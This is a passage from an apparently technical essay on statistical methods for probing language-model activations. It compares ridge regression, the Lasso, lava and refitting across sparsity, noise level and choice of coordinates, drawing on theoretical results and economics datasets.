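Donoho, Maleki and Montanari (2010), in *The Noise-Sensitivity Phase Transition in Compressed Sensing*, derived this formula before the theory behind it was fully proved. They present it as the highest risk the tuned Lasso can have for any coefficients, given k and the noise level. The risk approaches this limit when the coefficients are very large.

The fraction M/δ is the share of the total noise σ² + E that remains as error after one round of thresholding. With ten coefficients it is 0.16, so the rounds above converge quickly. It rises to 0.57 with 50 coefficients and 0.97 with 100. When M reaches δ, a round removes none of the total noise, and the formula gives an infinite risk. For 4,096 coordinates, this happens at about 42 coefficients with 256 labels, 104 with 512 labels and 270 with 1,024 labels. Doubling the labels therefore more than doubles this limit.

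David Donoho and Jared Tanner had already found the same boundary in a problem without noise. For Gaussian X, the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights recovers the true β with high probability below the boundary and almost always fails above it. Donoho and colleagues showed that adding noise doesn't lower the number of coefficients at which this boundary falls. The Lasso's error is at most a fixed multiple of σ² below the boundary and has no such limit above it.

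A particular probe can have a finite error even when the worst case is infinite. The worst case arises only when the coefficients are enormous compared with the label noise, and in the running example r² is only four times σ². For 100 coefficients, the strong-coefficient formula gives an excess risk of about 7.5. A tuned Lasso's excess risk can't be that high, because a large enough penalty sets every weight to zero, which gives an excess risk of 1. So here we have to solve the full pair of equations with the actual coefficient sizes.

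### The Lasso and ridge on the running example

The table does this for p = 4,096, n = 512, r² = 1 and σ² = 0.25, with k equal coefficients and the penalty that gives the lowest excess risk. The last two columns count the coordinates with non-zero Lasso weights.

| k | Coefficient size ÷ s | Lasso excess risk | Ridge excess risk | Cosine of Lasso weights with β | Relevant coordinates kept | Irrelevant coordinates kept |
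|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 10 | 70 |
| 50 | 4.2 | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 49 | 240 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 63 | 220 |
| 200 | 1.5 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 49 | 120 |

As k rises, each coefficient gets smaller because the same total signal is divided among more of them, and the noise s grows because the total error is larger. At k = 10 the coefficients are 13 times the noise, so soft thresholding easily separates them from zeros. At k = 200 a typical relevant coordinate is below the threshold, and the Lasso misses three quarters of the relevant coordinates.

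The Lasso and ridge have the same risk when about 165 coordinates are relevant, or 4% of the total. This is well past the breakdown point of 104, where the Lasso's risk doesn't change sharply in this example because the coefficients are already fairly weak. The Lasso has a large advantage only for much sparser concepts. With 50 relevant coordinates, about 1% of the total, it removes two thirds of the error of a probe that has learned nothing, while ridge removes a tenth.

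These figures apply only if the prober uses the coordinates in which the concept is sparse. The coordinates must also be independent, so the figures are comparable to ridge's 0.90 rather than to the much better results ridge can get from high-variance directions.

### Finding the right coordinates

At k = 10 the Lasso predicts well and its weight vector points in almost the same direction as β, but 70 of its 80 non-zero weights are on irrelevant coordinates. These 70 weights are small, so together they contribute only about 0.008 of the excess risk of 0.047. The rest comes from noise and shrinkage in the ten relevant weights. The irrelevant weights are a serious problem, though, for a researcher who wants to read the list of selected coordinates as an explanation of how the network represents the concept.

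Raising the threshold from 2.4s to 4.1s excludes nearly every irrelevant coordinate, because the largest of 4,086 independent noise terms is usually around √(2 log 4,086) ≈ 4.1 times their standard deviation, s. But the higher threshold also shrinks the relevant weights more, which raises the excess risk from 0.05 to 0.13. No single penalty is best for both predicting well and excluding irrelevant coordinates, and cross-validation selects the penalty based on prediction.

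Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, found how many labels the Lasso needs to select exactly the right coordinates, with the right signs. For independent Gaussian coordinates the threshold is

n = 2k log(p − k) + k + 1.

For k = 10 this is 177 labels. With 512 labels, the largest k that satisfies the condition is 28.

Leaving out the label noise shows where the threshold comes from. Shrinking each of the k relevant weights by θ leaves variance kθ² in the labels unexplained. Every irrelevant coordinate is slightly correlated with this unexplained part by chance. The largest of these correlations grows in proportion to θ, but so does the cutoff that has to exclude them, so a larger penalty doesn't help. The only remedy is more labels, which make the chance correlations smaller.

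Even with enough labels, the Lasso can miss relevant coordinates whose coefficients are small. Wainwright's theorem also requires the penalty to be large enough to exclude the label noise, and the smallest non-zero coefficient to be large compared with that penalty. In the running example, the ten non-zero coefficients are 0.32 each. With 200 labels, already above the 177-label threshold, excluding the irrelevant coordinates would take a threshold on the coefficients of about 0.29, and the Lasso would lose around four of the ten relevant ones. The Lasso needs roughly 300 labels to keep all ten reliably.

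When k is a fixed share of p and n grows in proportion to p, the formula also rules out exact selection, because log(p − k) keeps growing. Wainwright proves that the probability of success then goes to zero for any penalty. Without noise, the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights can recover β even when k is a fixed share of p.

### False discoveries with strong signals

In *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path*, Su, Bogdan and Candès (2015) showed that the Lasso can select irrelevant coordinates even when effects are strong and regressors are uncorrelated. They simulated 1,010 examples with 1,000 independent Gaussian coordinates, 200 of which had a coefficient of 4, and label noise with standard deviation 1. Lowering the penalty from a high value lets coordinates into the fit one after another. Over 100 runs, the Lasso admitted on average only 32 of the 200 relevant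 coordinates before the first irrelevant one. By the time it had found all 200, about 15% of its selections were irrelevant.

Ordinary least squares did better at this task on the same data: ranking the coordinates by the size of their weights put all 200 relevant ones at the top. The comparison is possible only because there were slightly more examples than coordinates, but it supports Su and colleagues' explanation that shrinkage causes the false discoveries. When the Lasso shrinks the weights of relevant coordinates, part of their signal stays in the residuals, where it acts like noise even if the labels are perfect. Su and colleagues also show that penalizing the number of non-zero weights, which doesn't shrink them, avoids the problem.

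Their main theorem gives the lowest possible share of false discoveries for each share of relevant coordinates found, for any coefficients and penalty. With 4,096 coordinates and 512 labels, the formula implies that a Lasso that finds all 50 relevant coordinates also selects at least 10 irrelevant ones. This minimum is about 260 for 100 relevant coordinates and practically zero for 10. The theorem assumes that the number of relevant coordinates, k, is a fixed share of the total, p, so it doesn't contradict Wainwright's guarantee for sparser concepts.

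Su and colleagues mention earlier advice to use the Lasso to screen variables rather than to select the final model. This seems sensible for probes too. In the example with k = 10, the Lasso reduces 4,096 candidates to about 80, including all the relevant ones, and a researcher can then test those 80 on new data or by intervening on the network.

### Too many selected coordinates

The number of non-zero weights also helps diagnose a bad fit. Bellec (2025), in *The Lasso error is bounded iff its active set size is bounded*, studies a fixed penalty as n and p grow together, with p at least as large as n. He proves that the error in the weights stays bounded if and only if the number of non-zero weights stays below cn for some constant c < 1. The result doesn't assume β is sparse.

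Selecting nearly n coordinates might be dangerous because the fit then has almost as many free weights as labels. Bellec proves that a Lasso with bounded error can't select that many. Every selected coordinate must have the same absolute correlation with the residuals, set by the penalty, so selecting many coordinates requires large residuals. But if the error is bounded, a fit that selects nearly n coordinates has residuals close to zero, which contradicts this requirement.

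Ridge has no such constraint, since it normally gives all p coordinates non-zero weights and can still have a bounded error. With the Lasso, someone training a probe on 512 labels can rule out any penalty that leaves close to 512 non-zero weights, even without knowing how sparse the concept is, although the theorem gives no exact cutoff.

### The limit for any method

No method can find ten relevant coordinates among 4,096 from only a few labels. There are about 4 × 10²⁹ possible sets of ten, so identifying one takes 98 bits of information. With a signal-to-noise ratio of 4, each label supplies at most ½ log₂(1 + 4), or 1.16 bits. Finding the set therefore takes at least about 85 labels, even if computing power is unlimited and the size and sign of the coefficients are known in advance.

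Reeves, Xu and Zadik (2019), in *The All-or-Nothing Phenomenon in Sparse Linear Regression*, proved that this count gives the true limit for large problems, and that the change there is abrupt. They assume that every non-zero coefficient equals 1, so that k/σ² is the signal-to-noise ratio, and find the critical number of labels

n* = 2k log(p/k)/log(1 + k/σ²).

Above n*, trying every set of k coordinates and keeping the best fit recovers nearly all the relevant ones. Below n*, no method can recover any fixed fraction of them. For k = 10 and a signal-to-noise ratio of 4, the formula gives 75 labels. (It is lower than 85 because it approximates the number of possible sets, and the approximation is rough when k is small.)

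The first 90% of the necessary labels barely reduce the error, because a label supplies its full 1.16 bits only while the coordinates are as uncertain as they were at the start. Once an estimate explains part of the signal, the next label is more predictable and supplies less information. Exhaustive search succeeds at n* labels, which provide just enough information only if every label supplies the maximum. So the error can't fall appreciably before n*.

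The impossibility result requires a high signal-to-noise ratio and a k well below √p, which is 64 here. It therefore covers very sparse concepts, for which n* is a vanishing share of p and ridge also learns almost nothing from n* labels. If k is a fixed share of p, the best achievable error can still drop sharply at some number of labels, but it falls somewhat before that point and stays above zero after it. *It was "all" for "nothing"* (2021) lists generalized linear models, which include logistic regression, among the settings where researchers have established the all-or-nothing phenomenon, so it isn't specific to continuous labels.

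Between 75 and 177 labels, the data determine the ten coordinates, but the Lasso doesn't find them. *Price of Quality* (Chaabouni and Gamarnik, 2026) describes this as a range in which researchers believe that no polynomial-time algorithm succeeds. The evidence is that the problem has an overlap gap, which means that sets of coordinates that fit the data well are either very similar or very different. Algorithms that improve a solution step by step often fail on such problems. This isn't a proof, but it suggests that a practical replacement for the Lasso is unlikely to need far fewer labels in this setting.

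*The Query Channel* (2026) found the same ordering of methods in experiments on a related problem, in which a model's output is explained by masking parts of the input and regressing the output on the masks. The maximum-likelihood method began to identify the relevant parts when the number of queries was close to the information limit. The Lasso needed more queries, and least squares needed the most.

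Chaabouni and Gamarnik's own results are about labels of mixed quality, such as a few from human experts and many from a language model. They show that a Lasso that ignores the source of each label has the same sample-size threshold as before, and that good and bad labels count equally toward it. Only the average noise matters, and it affects the penalty and how large the coefficients must be. For k = 10, the threshold is 177, so 50 careful labels and 150 noisy ones exceed it, but the smallest coefficient must still be large enough relative to the average noise of all 200.

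## When does ridge match or beat the Lasso?

In the running example, with 512 labels and 4,096 independent coordinates, the Lasso beats ridge when fewer than about 165 coordinates are relevant. But the Lasso can lose even on a very sparse concept if the labels are noisy enough. Its shrinkage also reduces its accuracy, including on sparse concepts.

### Many small effects

Suppose all 4,096 coordinates matter equally. Each coefficient is then 1/64, or about 0.016, while the noise s in its measurement is about 0.047. Ridge multiplies every measurement by roughly 0.1, which keeps a tenth of the signal but only a hundredth of the noise variance. The improvement per coordinate is tiny, but together the 4,096 improvements reduce the excess risk from 1 to 0.90.

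The Lasso discards a coordinate unless its measurement exceeds a threshold. If the coefficient is a third the size of the noise, its measurement exceeds a high threshold only when the noise is large, so the coordinates the Lasso keeps are mostly the noisiest ones. Lowering the threshold keeps more signal, but the noise increases faster. In this example, no choice of penalty brings the Lasso's excess risk below 0.99.

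### Weak signals

Coefficients can also be small relative to the noise when only a few are non-zero. The next table varies the label noise, with ten equal coefficients, 512 labels and r² = 1 held fixed.

| Label variation the best readout explains | Coefficient size ÷ s | Lasso excess risk | Ridge excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 3.3 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 2.3 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
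| 5% | 1.6 | 0.997 | 0.994 |

In the last row, ridge beats the Lasso even though only ten of the 4,096 coordinates are relevant. But the margin is only 0.003, and both probes are useless.

The theory of this regime comes mainly from economics, where readouts that explain 5% of the variation are common. *Can Machines Learn Weak Signals?* (Shen and Xiu, 2025) calls signals weak when always predicting zero is asymptotically as good as the best possible predictor. The paper's conditions roughly require r² to shrink while the number of non-zero coefficients stays well above nr². The typical squared coefficient is then far below 1/n, the scale of the noise in its measurement.

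Since every sensible method looks like the zero predictor to leading order in this regime, Shen and Xiu compare the small differences that remain. For independent coordinates, their theorem implies that tuned ridge improves on zero by about

δr⁴/σ².

As a share of r², this is δ times the signal-to-noise ratio. In the last row of the table it is 0.7%, close to the 0.6% from the exact formula. Cross-validation finds the right ridge penalty under some further conditions. Any exact fit to the labels, including the minimum-norm fit, does worse than predicting zero. The Lasso can't beat predicting zero at any penalty the theorem covers, and it matches it only when the penalty is large enough to set every coefficient to zero.

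Under the same theory, when coordinates are independent, the held-out R² of tuned ridge is about n/p times the square of the best readout's R². With n = 512 labels and p = 4,096 coordinates, if the best readout explains 5% of the variation, a ridge probe would have a held-out R² of about 0.03%. A score near zero is therefore poor evidence that the network doesn't represent the concept.

Shen and Xiu's simulations used 500 examples and 300 mildly correlated coordinates. With 60 non-zero coefficients on average and a true R² of 5%, ridge did better than setting every coefficient to zero in at least three quarters of 1,000 samples, and its excess risk was about 4% lower in the median sample. The Lasso did no better than all-zero coefficients in the median sample. At an R² of 50%, the Lasso did better than ridge.

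They conclude, correctly, that ridge keeps its lead under extreme sparsity if the signal is weak enough, but how weak it must be depends heavily on k, the number of non-zero coefficients. In their robustness table, with k around six and an R² of 5%, the median Lasso fit removed roughly 18% of the all-zero estimate's excess risk and the median ridge fit about 2%. The Lasso lost its advantage only when they cut the R² to 2%. They also analyze a model with one direct measurement per coordinate and a single non-zero coefficient. They prove that if the coefficient is below about 0.3 noise standard deviations (for 4,096 coordinates), the Lasso almost never beats the all-zero estimate, while some ridge penalty does so at least half the time. This is a weak guarantee for ridge, since the penalty can be chosen with hindsight.

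Most truth probes are far from this regime, but probes for rare behaviour may be close to it. In the earlier example of two Gaussian clouds, a linear readout explains 80% of the variation in balanced labels. With ten spam emails among 1,760, as in one of Tyagi and Heimersheim's experiments, it would explain only 8%, because the labels hardly vary. If ten coordinates contributed equally to the separation, each would still differ between the classes by about four times the noise, and the Lasso could find them. With 50 coordinates, the ratio would be 1.8.

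### The best penalty at each noise level

Ridge and the Lasso are both bridge estimators, which penalise the sum of |bⱼ|^q, with q = 1 for the Lasso and q = 2 for ridge. Wang, Weng and Maleki (2017), in *Which bridge estimator is the best for variable selection?*, worked out the error of the whole family in the proportional regime. As the noise variance σ² grows, every tuned bridge estimator approaches the error of the zero predictor. For q above 1, the improvement over the zero predictor shrinks like 1/σ² and is largest for ridge. For the Lasso, it shrinks exponentially fast in σ². At low noise, given enough labels, the Lasso is best.

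Wang and colleagues also prove a result about selection. Suppose a researcher fits two bridge estimators and keeps only the coordinates with large weights, setting each cutoff so that the same share of the relevant coordinates survives. The estimator with the smaller squared error then gives no more false discoveries than the other. With very noisy labels, thresholding a ridge probe is therefore a better way to find the relevant coordinates than thresholding a Lasso probe, even though ridge never sets a weight to zero. *Does SLOPE outperform bridge regression?* (2019) finds that, with large noise, ridge also does better than SLOPE, a relative of the Lasso that penalises larger weights more heavily, even when the true vector is sparse.

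A method outside these families might still do better. Ghosh, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Signal-to-noise ratio aware minimax analysis of sparse linear regression*, look for the estimator with the lowest worst-case error among all estimators, given k and a limit on the average squared size of the non-zero coefficients. As k/p goes to zero, they find three cases.

- If the coefficients are small relative to the noise, ridge is optimal to second order. (To first order, predicting zero is just as good.)
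- If they are larger than the noise but well below √log(p/k) times it, ridge is no longer optimal. An estimator that soft-thresholds and then also shrinks what is left comes close to the optimum.
- Well above that level, methods such as the Lasso achieve the best possible leading-order error, up to a constant.

For k = 10 coordinates out of p = 4,096, √log(p/k) is about 2.5, near the ratio where the Lasso's advantage fades in the table above. Simulations by Ghosh and colleagues with 500 examples and 500 or 1,000 coordinates showed the same three ranges. Ridge did best at high noise, the combined estimator at intermediate noise, and the Lasso at low noise.

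### Shrinkage bias and refitting

The Lasso can also do badly even when the concept is sparse, because it shrinks the large weights too. In the running example with ten relevant coordinates, the threshold that excludes nearly all the irrelevant coordinates gives an excess risk of 0.13, and almost all of that comes from shrinkage.

The usual remedy is to refit the selected coordinates with less shrinkage. Ordinary least squares on the ten relevant coordinates alone would have an excess risk of about 0.005. However, refitting after a low threshold is risky because it also removes the shrinkage from the 70 irrelevant coordinates that the prediction-optimal Lasso keeps.

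A compromise is the Lasso–Ridge estimator of Liu (2025), in *Lasso-Ridge Refitting*. It fits the Lasso, fixes the set of selected coordinates, and then minimises

(1/2n)‖y − Xb‖² + (λ_R/2)‖b − b_Lasso‖²

over weights on that set. A huge λ_R leaves the Lasso fit unchanged, and λ_R = 0 gives least squares on the selected coordinates. In simulations with five relevant coordinates out of 400, 200 labels and independent coordinates, refitting cut the prediction error to about a quarter of the Lasso's at the higher noise level. With 30 relevant coordinates instead of five, the Lasso's error was only 16% larger than the refitted one. Refitting made things worse in some small, noisy samples, such as 50 labels with five relevant coordinates out of 200. Some of the gains are implausibly large (a sixteenfold reduction in one case where the Lasso is near its breakdown point), so I would not read much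 into individual cells.

Liu (2026), in *Prediction Suboptimality of the Lasso in Sparse Linear Regression*, proves that a suitable refit lowers the expected prediction error on the training inputs whenever the Lasso penalty is somewhat above the largest correlation expected between any coordinate and the label noise. In the running example, that level is about 0.08 when the squared error is divided by 2n. The theorem doesn't apply to the penalty that predicts best, which is about 0.05, but it does apply to the stricter penalty of about 0.11 that excludes irrelevant coordinates. Refitting is therefore most clearly worthwhile for someone who chose the penalty to exclude those coordinates.

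### Rare and weak features in classification

With two classes, selection helps when the useful coordinates stand out from the noise. A coordinate's z-score, the difference between its class means divided by the standard error of that difference, measures how much it stands out. In the earlier example of two clouds, with 512 labels and centres 4 units apart, classifying by the difference of class means gets 88% of new examples right, however many coordinates are useful. If 100 coordinates share the separation equally, each has an expected z-score of 4.5, and dropping every coordinate with a score below 3 raises the accuracy to 97%. If 1,000 share it equally, the expected score is 1.4, and dropping every coordinate with a score below 1 lowers the accuracy to 87%.

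David Donoho and Jiashun Jin studied what happens when useful features are both rare and weak. In their model p^(1−a) of the p coordinates are useful, each with an expected z-score of √(2c log p). A larger a makes useful coordinates rarer, and a larger c makes them stronger. When the number of labels grows more slowly than any power of p, successful classification requires c to exceed

- 0, if a is at most 1/2;
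- a − 1/2, if a is between 1/2 and 3/4;
- (1 − √(1 − a))², if a is between 3/4 and 1.

Above this boundary, the error of higher criticism thresholding, which picks its threshold from the data, goes to zero. Below it, Jin proved that no trained classifier does better than guessing in the limit. For p = 4,096 and a = 3/4, the boundary corresponds to eight useful coordinates with z-scores of about 2. Around 170 useless coordinates would have scores at least that large by chance, so the eight are too weak to pick out, and they are too few for a method that uses every coordinate. These results hold in the limit of large p, so the numbers are only a rough guide. If the number of labels grows like a power of p, the region where every classifier fails is larger for the same z-scores, because a given z-score then corresponds to a smaller gap between the classes.

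### A few large coefficients and many small ones

A concept might depend strongly on a few coordinates and slightly on thousands of others. The Lasso would discard the small effects, and ridge would shrink the large ones almost to zero.

The elastic net applies the ridge and Lasso penalties to one set of weights. For orthogonal columns, it soft-thresholds each weight and then divides it by a constant. With penalties that match the earlier two-coordinate example, it turns the least-squares weights (3, 0.5) into (1, 0). The elastic net helps when useful coordinates are correlated, or in the middle range that Ghosh and colleagues describe, but it still sets small effects to zero and shrinks large ones twice.

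Victor Chernozhukov, Christian Hansen and Yuan Liao proposed an estimator called lava that splits the weights into a dense part b and a sparse part c and minimises

(1/n)‖y − X(b + c)‖² + λ₂‖b‖² + λ₁‖c‖₁.

Lava predicts with b + c. Small effects go into b, which only shrinks them, and large ones go mostly into c, which subtracts a fixed amount. With orthogonal columns and nλ₁ = nλ₂ = 1, lava turns (3, 0.5) into (2.5, 0.25), while ridge gives (1.5, 0.25) and the Lasso gives (2, 0). Chernozhukov and colleagues show that, with suitable penalties, lava has lower risk than both ridge and the Lasso when the signal is the sum of a sparse part and a dense part.

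How much this matters depends on the number of labels. Suppose half the signal in the running example lies in ten equal coefficients and the other half is spread over the remaining 4,086. A calculation like the one for the Lasso gives these excess risks.

| Labels | Ridge | Lasso | Lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| 2,048 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.38 |

With 512 labels, lava barely improves on the Lasso because no method can recover much of the dense half. Lava also has a second penalty to tune, and tuning it could easily cancel out a gain of 0.04.

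### The bet on sparsity

Jerome Friedman, Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani argue for using the Lasso even without knowing whether the true model is sparse, which they call the "bet on sparsity". The Lasso does well if the model is sparse, and little is lost by using it if the model is dense, because no method does well in that case.

I think the argument is right for independent coordinates and few labels. With 512 labels, choosing the Lasso over ridge can raise excess risk by at most about 0.10 and can lower it by up to 0.85. But with 2,048 labels, ridge reduces excess risk to 0.64 on a fully dense concept, an improvement that is no longer negligible.

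The argument's premise fails when activations vary much more in some directions than in others. In the earlier example with 64 high-variance directions, the minimum-norm fit had an excess risk of 0.08 on a concept that lay within those directions. If those directions are arbitrary mixtures of the recorded coordinates, the concept has thousands of non-zero weights, but a dense method still learns it from 512 labels because the effective dimension is small.

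I think the bet can still be defended here, because this concept is sparse in different coordinates. It uses at most 64 of the 4,096 principal directions. A Lasso run on those directions, without rescaling them to equal variance, would have an excess risk of about 0.04, which is lower than ridge's. This is practical if there are enough unlabelled activations to estimate the directions. But the bet then depends on the choice of coordinates, and someone who runs the Lasso on raw activations may have chosen the wrong ones.

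### Evidence from economics

In *Economic Predictions with Big Data: The Illusion of Sparsity* (2021), the economists Domenico Giannone, Michele Lenza and Giorgio Primiceri tested the sparsity assumption directly by fitting a Bayesian model to each of six well-known datasets. The model infers both the probability that a coefficient is non-zero and the typical size of the non-zero coefficients, so it can fit either a few large effects or many small ones. The posterior was usually spread over many models, often with many predictors, rather than concentrated on one sparse model. The clearest exception was a dataset on crime in US states, where the posterior concentrated on very low probabilities of a coefficient being non-zero.

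Shen and Xiu ran ridge and the Lasso on five similar datasets and an updated sixth. The scores below are out-of-sample R², so a negative score means the model predicted worse than the benchmark. The benchmark for industrial production uses past values of the series, and the one for court rulings uses two simple predictors and an intercept.

| Target | Data | Predictors | Ridge | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
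| US stock-market return | 74 years | 16 | 0.80% | −12.19% |
| Returns on individual stocks | monthly, 1957–2021 | 920 | 0.19% | 0.10% |
| US industrial production | monthly, 1960–2019 | 119 | 3.49% | 3.69% |
| Economic growth by country | 90 countries | 60 | 6.58% | −14.58% |
| Murder rates by US state | 576 observations | 284 | 0.48% | −1.01% |
| Rulings on property seizures | 312 observations | 138 | 1.89% | −3.43% |

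Ridge beats the Lasso in five of the six comparisons, though some of the margins are unreliable. On economic growth, a few extreme splits account for most of the Lasso's deficit, and without them the Lasso's score is −0.56%.

Shen and Xiu point out that this pattern doesn't necessarily support Giannone and colleagues, because weak signals would produce it even if most coefficients were zero. In the crime data, for example, earlier work found that the Lasso selected no control variables, which looks like extreme sparsity. Yet ridge does slightly better than the benchmark while spreading small weights over nearly all the predictors. So we can't conclude from an empty Lasso fit that the truth is sparse, or from a win for ridge that it is dense.

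*The Fragility of Sparsity* (Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard, 2024) found that in three empirical applications, choices with no effect on ordinary least squares, such as the baseline for a categorical variable, could move sparsity-based estimates by two standard errors or more. Suppose a variable has ten categories and only the first has a different effect from the rest. Only one coefficient is non-zero if the baseline is one of the other nine categories, but all nine coefficients are non-zero if the baseline is the first. Changing the baseline also affects ridge, because it changes the penalty, but rotating the features does not. The paper also develops tests of the sparsity assumption, which tended to reject it in all three applications.

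These datasets have weaker signals and fewer predictors than most probing problems, so they provide little evidence about how sparse concepts are in language models. They are better evidence that one can't identify sparsity by comparing the error rates of ridge and the Lasso without also checking the signal strength and the choice of coordinates.

### Comparing the methods on probe data

The following procedure includes those checks. For yes-or-no labels, the same steps work with logistic versions of each method.

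1. Fix the coordinates and their scaling before looking at any results. Estimate means and variances on the training data only.
2. Split the data into folds, keeping related examples (such as statements from one template) in the same fold. Tune each penalty inside the training folds.
3. Fit a constant prediction, ridge, the Lasso, a refitted Lasso and lava on the same splits. Compare squared error or log loss as well as AUROC, and look at the differences split by split.
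4. Apply a random rotation to the scaled activations and repeat. Ridge's predictions won't change, apart from rounding. If the Lasso's advantage came from sparsity in the original coordinates, most of it should disappear.
5. Generate artificial labels from the real activations, with a known k and about the same noise, and run the comparison on them. This shows how large a gap to expect from sparse and dense concepts given these correlations and this many labels.
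6. Repeat with fewer labels to see whether the ranking is stable.

| Result | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| The Lasso clearly beats ridge, and rotation removes the lead | The label has a sparse readout in these coordinates, and the signal is strong enough to find it |
| Only the refitted Lasso beats ridge | The readout is probably sparse, and shrinkage was hiding it |
| Ridge beats the Lasso, and both are far better than a constant | The readout is dense in these coordinates, probably along high-variance directions. It may be sparse in others |
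| Ridge is slightly better than a constant, and the Lasso keeps almost nothing | The signal is weak for this many labels. The result says nothing about sparsity |
| Lava beats both by more than the variation between splits | A few large effects and many small ones |
| Ridge and the Lasso tie well above a constant | The data don't distinguish sparse from dense. Correlated coordinates can make several different readouts predict equally well |
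| Nothing beats a constant | The concept may be absent, nonlinear, or too rare and weak for any method at this sample size |

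## In which coordinates could a concept be sparse?

Rotating activations preserves all their information, but a concept that depended on one coordinate may then depend on thousands. The Lasso therefore needs coordinates in which the concept is sparse.

### Ridge, the Lasso and rotation

If we replace every activation x by Ux, where U is a rotation matrix, the rotated weights Ub make the same predictions as b did before, because (Ub)ᵀ(Ux) = bᵀx. The ridge penalty is also unchanged, so ridge regression gives the rotated version of its old weights and the same predictions. The Lasso penalty does change, so the Lasso may give a different fit.

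Suppose a concept depends only on the first of four coordinates, so β = (1, 0, 0, 0). The rotation with rows ½(1, 1, 1, 1), ½(1, −1, 1, −1), ½(1, 1, −1, −1) and ½(1, −1, −1, 1) turns β into (½, ½, ½, ½) and the activation (3, 0, 1, 0) into (2, 2, 1, 1). The true readout is 3 in both coordinate systems. The table shows what ridge (nλ = 1) and the Lasso (λ = 0.4) predict for this activation if the training columns are orthonormal and the labels have no noise.

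| Coordinates | Ridge weights | Ridge prediction | Lasso weights | Lasso prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.5, 0, 0, 0) | 1.5 | (0.6, 0, 0, 0) | 1.8 |
| Rotated | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 1.5 | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.6 |

In the running example, a similar rotation spreads a single coordinate over 4,096 weights of 1/64 each. With 512 labels, the Lasso's excess risk rises from about 0.006 to 0.99, while ridge's stays at 0.90.

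### How many labels rotation invariance costs

A learner is rotationally invariant if rotating the training and test inputs together never changes its predictions. *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) shows that as the number of irrelevant features grows, the number of labels needed grows only logarithmically for logistic regression with the Lasso's penalty, but at least linearly in the worst case for any rotationally invariant learner, even if the label depends on a single feature.

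The second result follows from a rotation argument. Under some distribution of inputs, learning some linear classifier on p coordinates takes a number of labels proportional to p. We can rotate that problem so that the classifier depends only on the first coordinate. A rotationally invariant learner does equally well on both versions, so it needs just as many labels when only one feature is relevant.

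Ng's simulations used 100 training examples and up to 1,000 features, only one of which was relevant. The error stayed very low with the Lasso penalty and approached 50% with the ridge penalty.

Many standard methods are rotationally invariant, including the difference of class means, support vector machines with the usual kernels, and neural networks trained by backpropagation from a symmetric random start. Rescaling every coordinate to unit variance breaks the invariance, so a ridge probe on standardised activations depends slightly on the axes.

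*Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues, 2024) proves that any rotationally invariant method that learns one feature out of p from n examples has an error of at least 1 − n/p if the inputs are the rows of an orthogonal ±1 matrix. For the running example's 512 labels and 4,096 coordinates, this bound is 0.875, which is also ridge's excess risk with noiseless labels. The bound falls to zero at n = p, but the paper also proves that these methods remain suboptimal beyond that point if the labels are noisy.

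Randomly drawn yes-or-no labels are noisy enough to put rotationally invariant methods at a disadvantage when the concept is sparse. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies labels drawn from a logistic model, with more examples (n) than coordinates (p). The excess log loss of a rotationally invariant method is at least of order (p − 1)/n, while the best rate for concepts that use only k coordinates is about (k log p)/n. With k = 10 and p = 4,096, the first is about 50 times the second, ignoring constants. The paper's guarantee for one simple sparse method falls somewhat short of the best rate because it includes a term that doesn't shrink as n grows.

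A training method that depends on the choice of axes isn't necessarily better at finding sparse concepts. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, depends on the axes, but Warmuth and colleagues found that in sparse regression the weights it trains curve away from the sparse solution and fit the noise before the signal. So we shouldn't expect a probe trained with Adam and no Lasso penalty to share the Lasso's advantage.

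All these lower bounds assume either a worst-case distribution of inputs or one with no preferred directions, so they don't rule out that ridge regression learns quickly from real activations.

### Neurons, residual-stream axes and principal components

A neuron is a hidden unit in one of a transformer's feed-forward layers. The network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons would change what it computes. This gives some reason to expect individual neurons to carry meaning.

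The axes of the residual stream have no such role. *QuaRot* (2024) explains that one can rotate the activations between a transformer's blocks and adjust the neighbouring weights so that the output stays the same.

Training may still favour some axes, because Adam scales the update to each weight separately. On a small recovery task in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026), a dense rotation changed the matrix that Adam fitted by about a third of its size, though no set of axes gave systematically better results. Transformers have a few outlier channels with very large values, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reports the hypothesis that they come from the choice of optimiser. *S2D* (2026) cites earlier work in which rotating the training basis removed them without hurting performance. So the residual axes aren't completely arbitrary,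 but that is no reason to expect truth or deception to lie along one of them.

Principal components are a third option. Ng points out that a method that first converts the data to principal components is still rotationally invariant, because the components rotate with the data. A Lasso on principal components is therefore subject to the linear lower bound. It can still do well when the unequal variances of the activations identify useful directions, as in the earlier example with 64 high-variance directions. If all the variances are equal, the components are arbitrary and the Lasso gains nothing.

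| Coordinates | Number in the running example | Why a concept might be sparse in them | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Several times 4,096 | The network treats each one separately | One neuron often responds to several features |
| Residual-stream axes | 4,096 | Adam may favour some of them | Rotating them need not affect the output |
| Principal components | At most 4,096 | The concept may lie in a few high-variance directions | They are perpendicular and can't outnumber the dimensions |
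| Dictionary latents | 16,384 to millions | One latent may match the concept | They are estimates and may miss the concept |

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

The last row is there because a network may store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The features can't all have perpendicular directions, so some must overlap.

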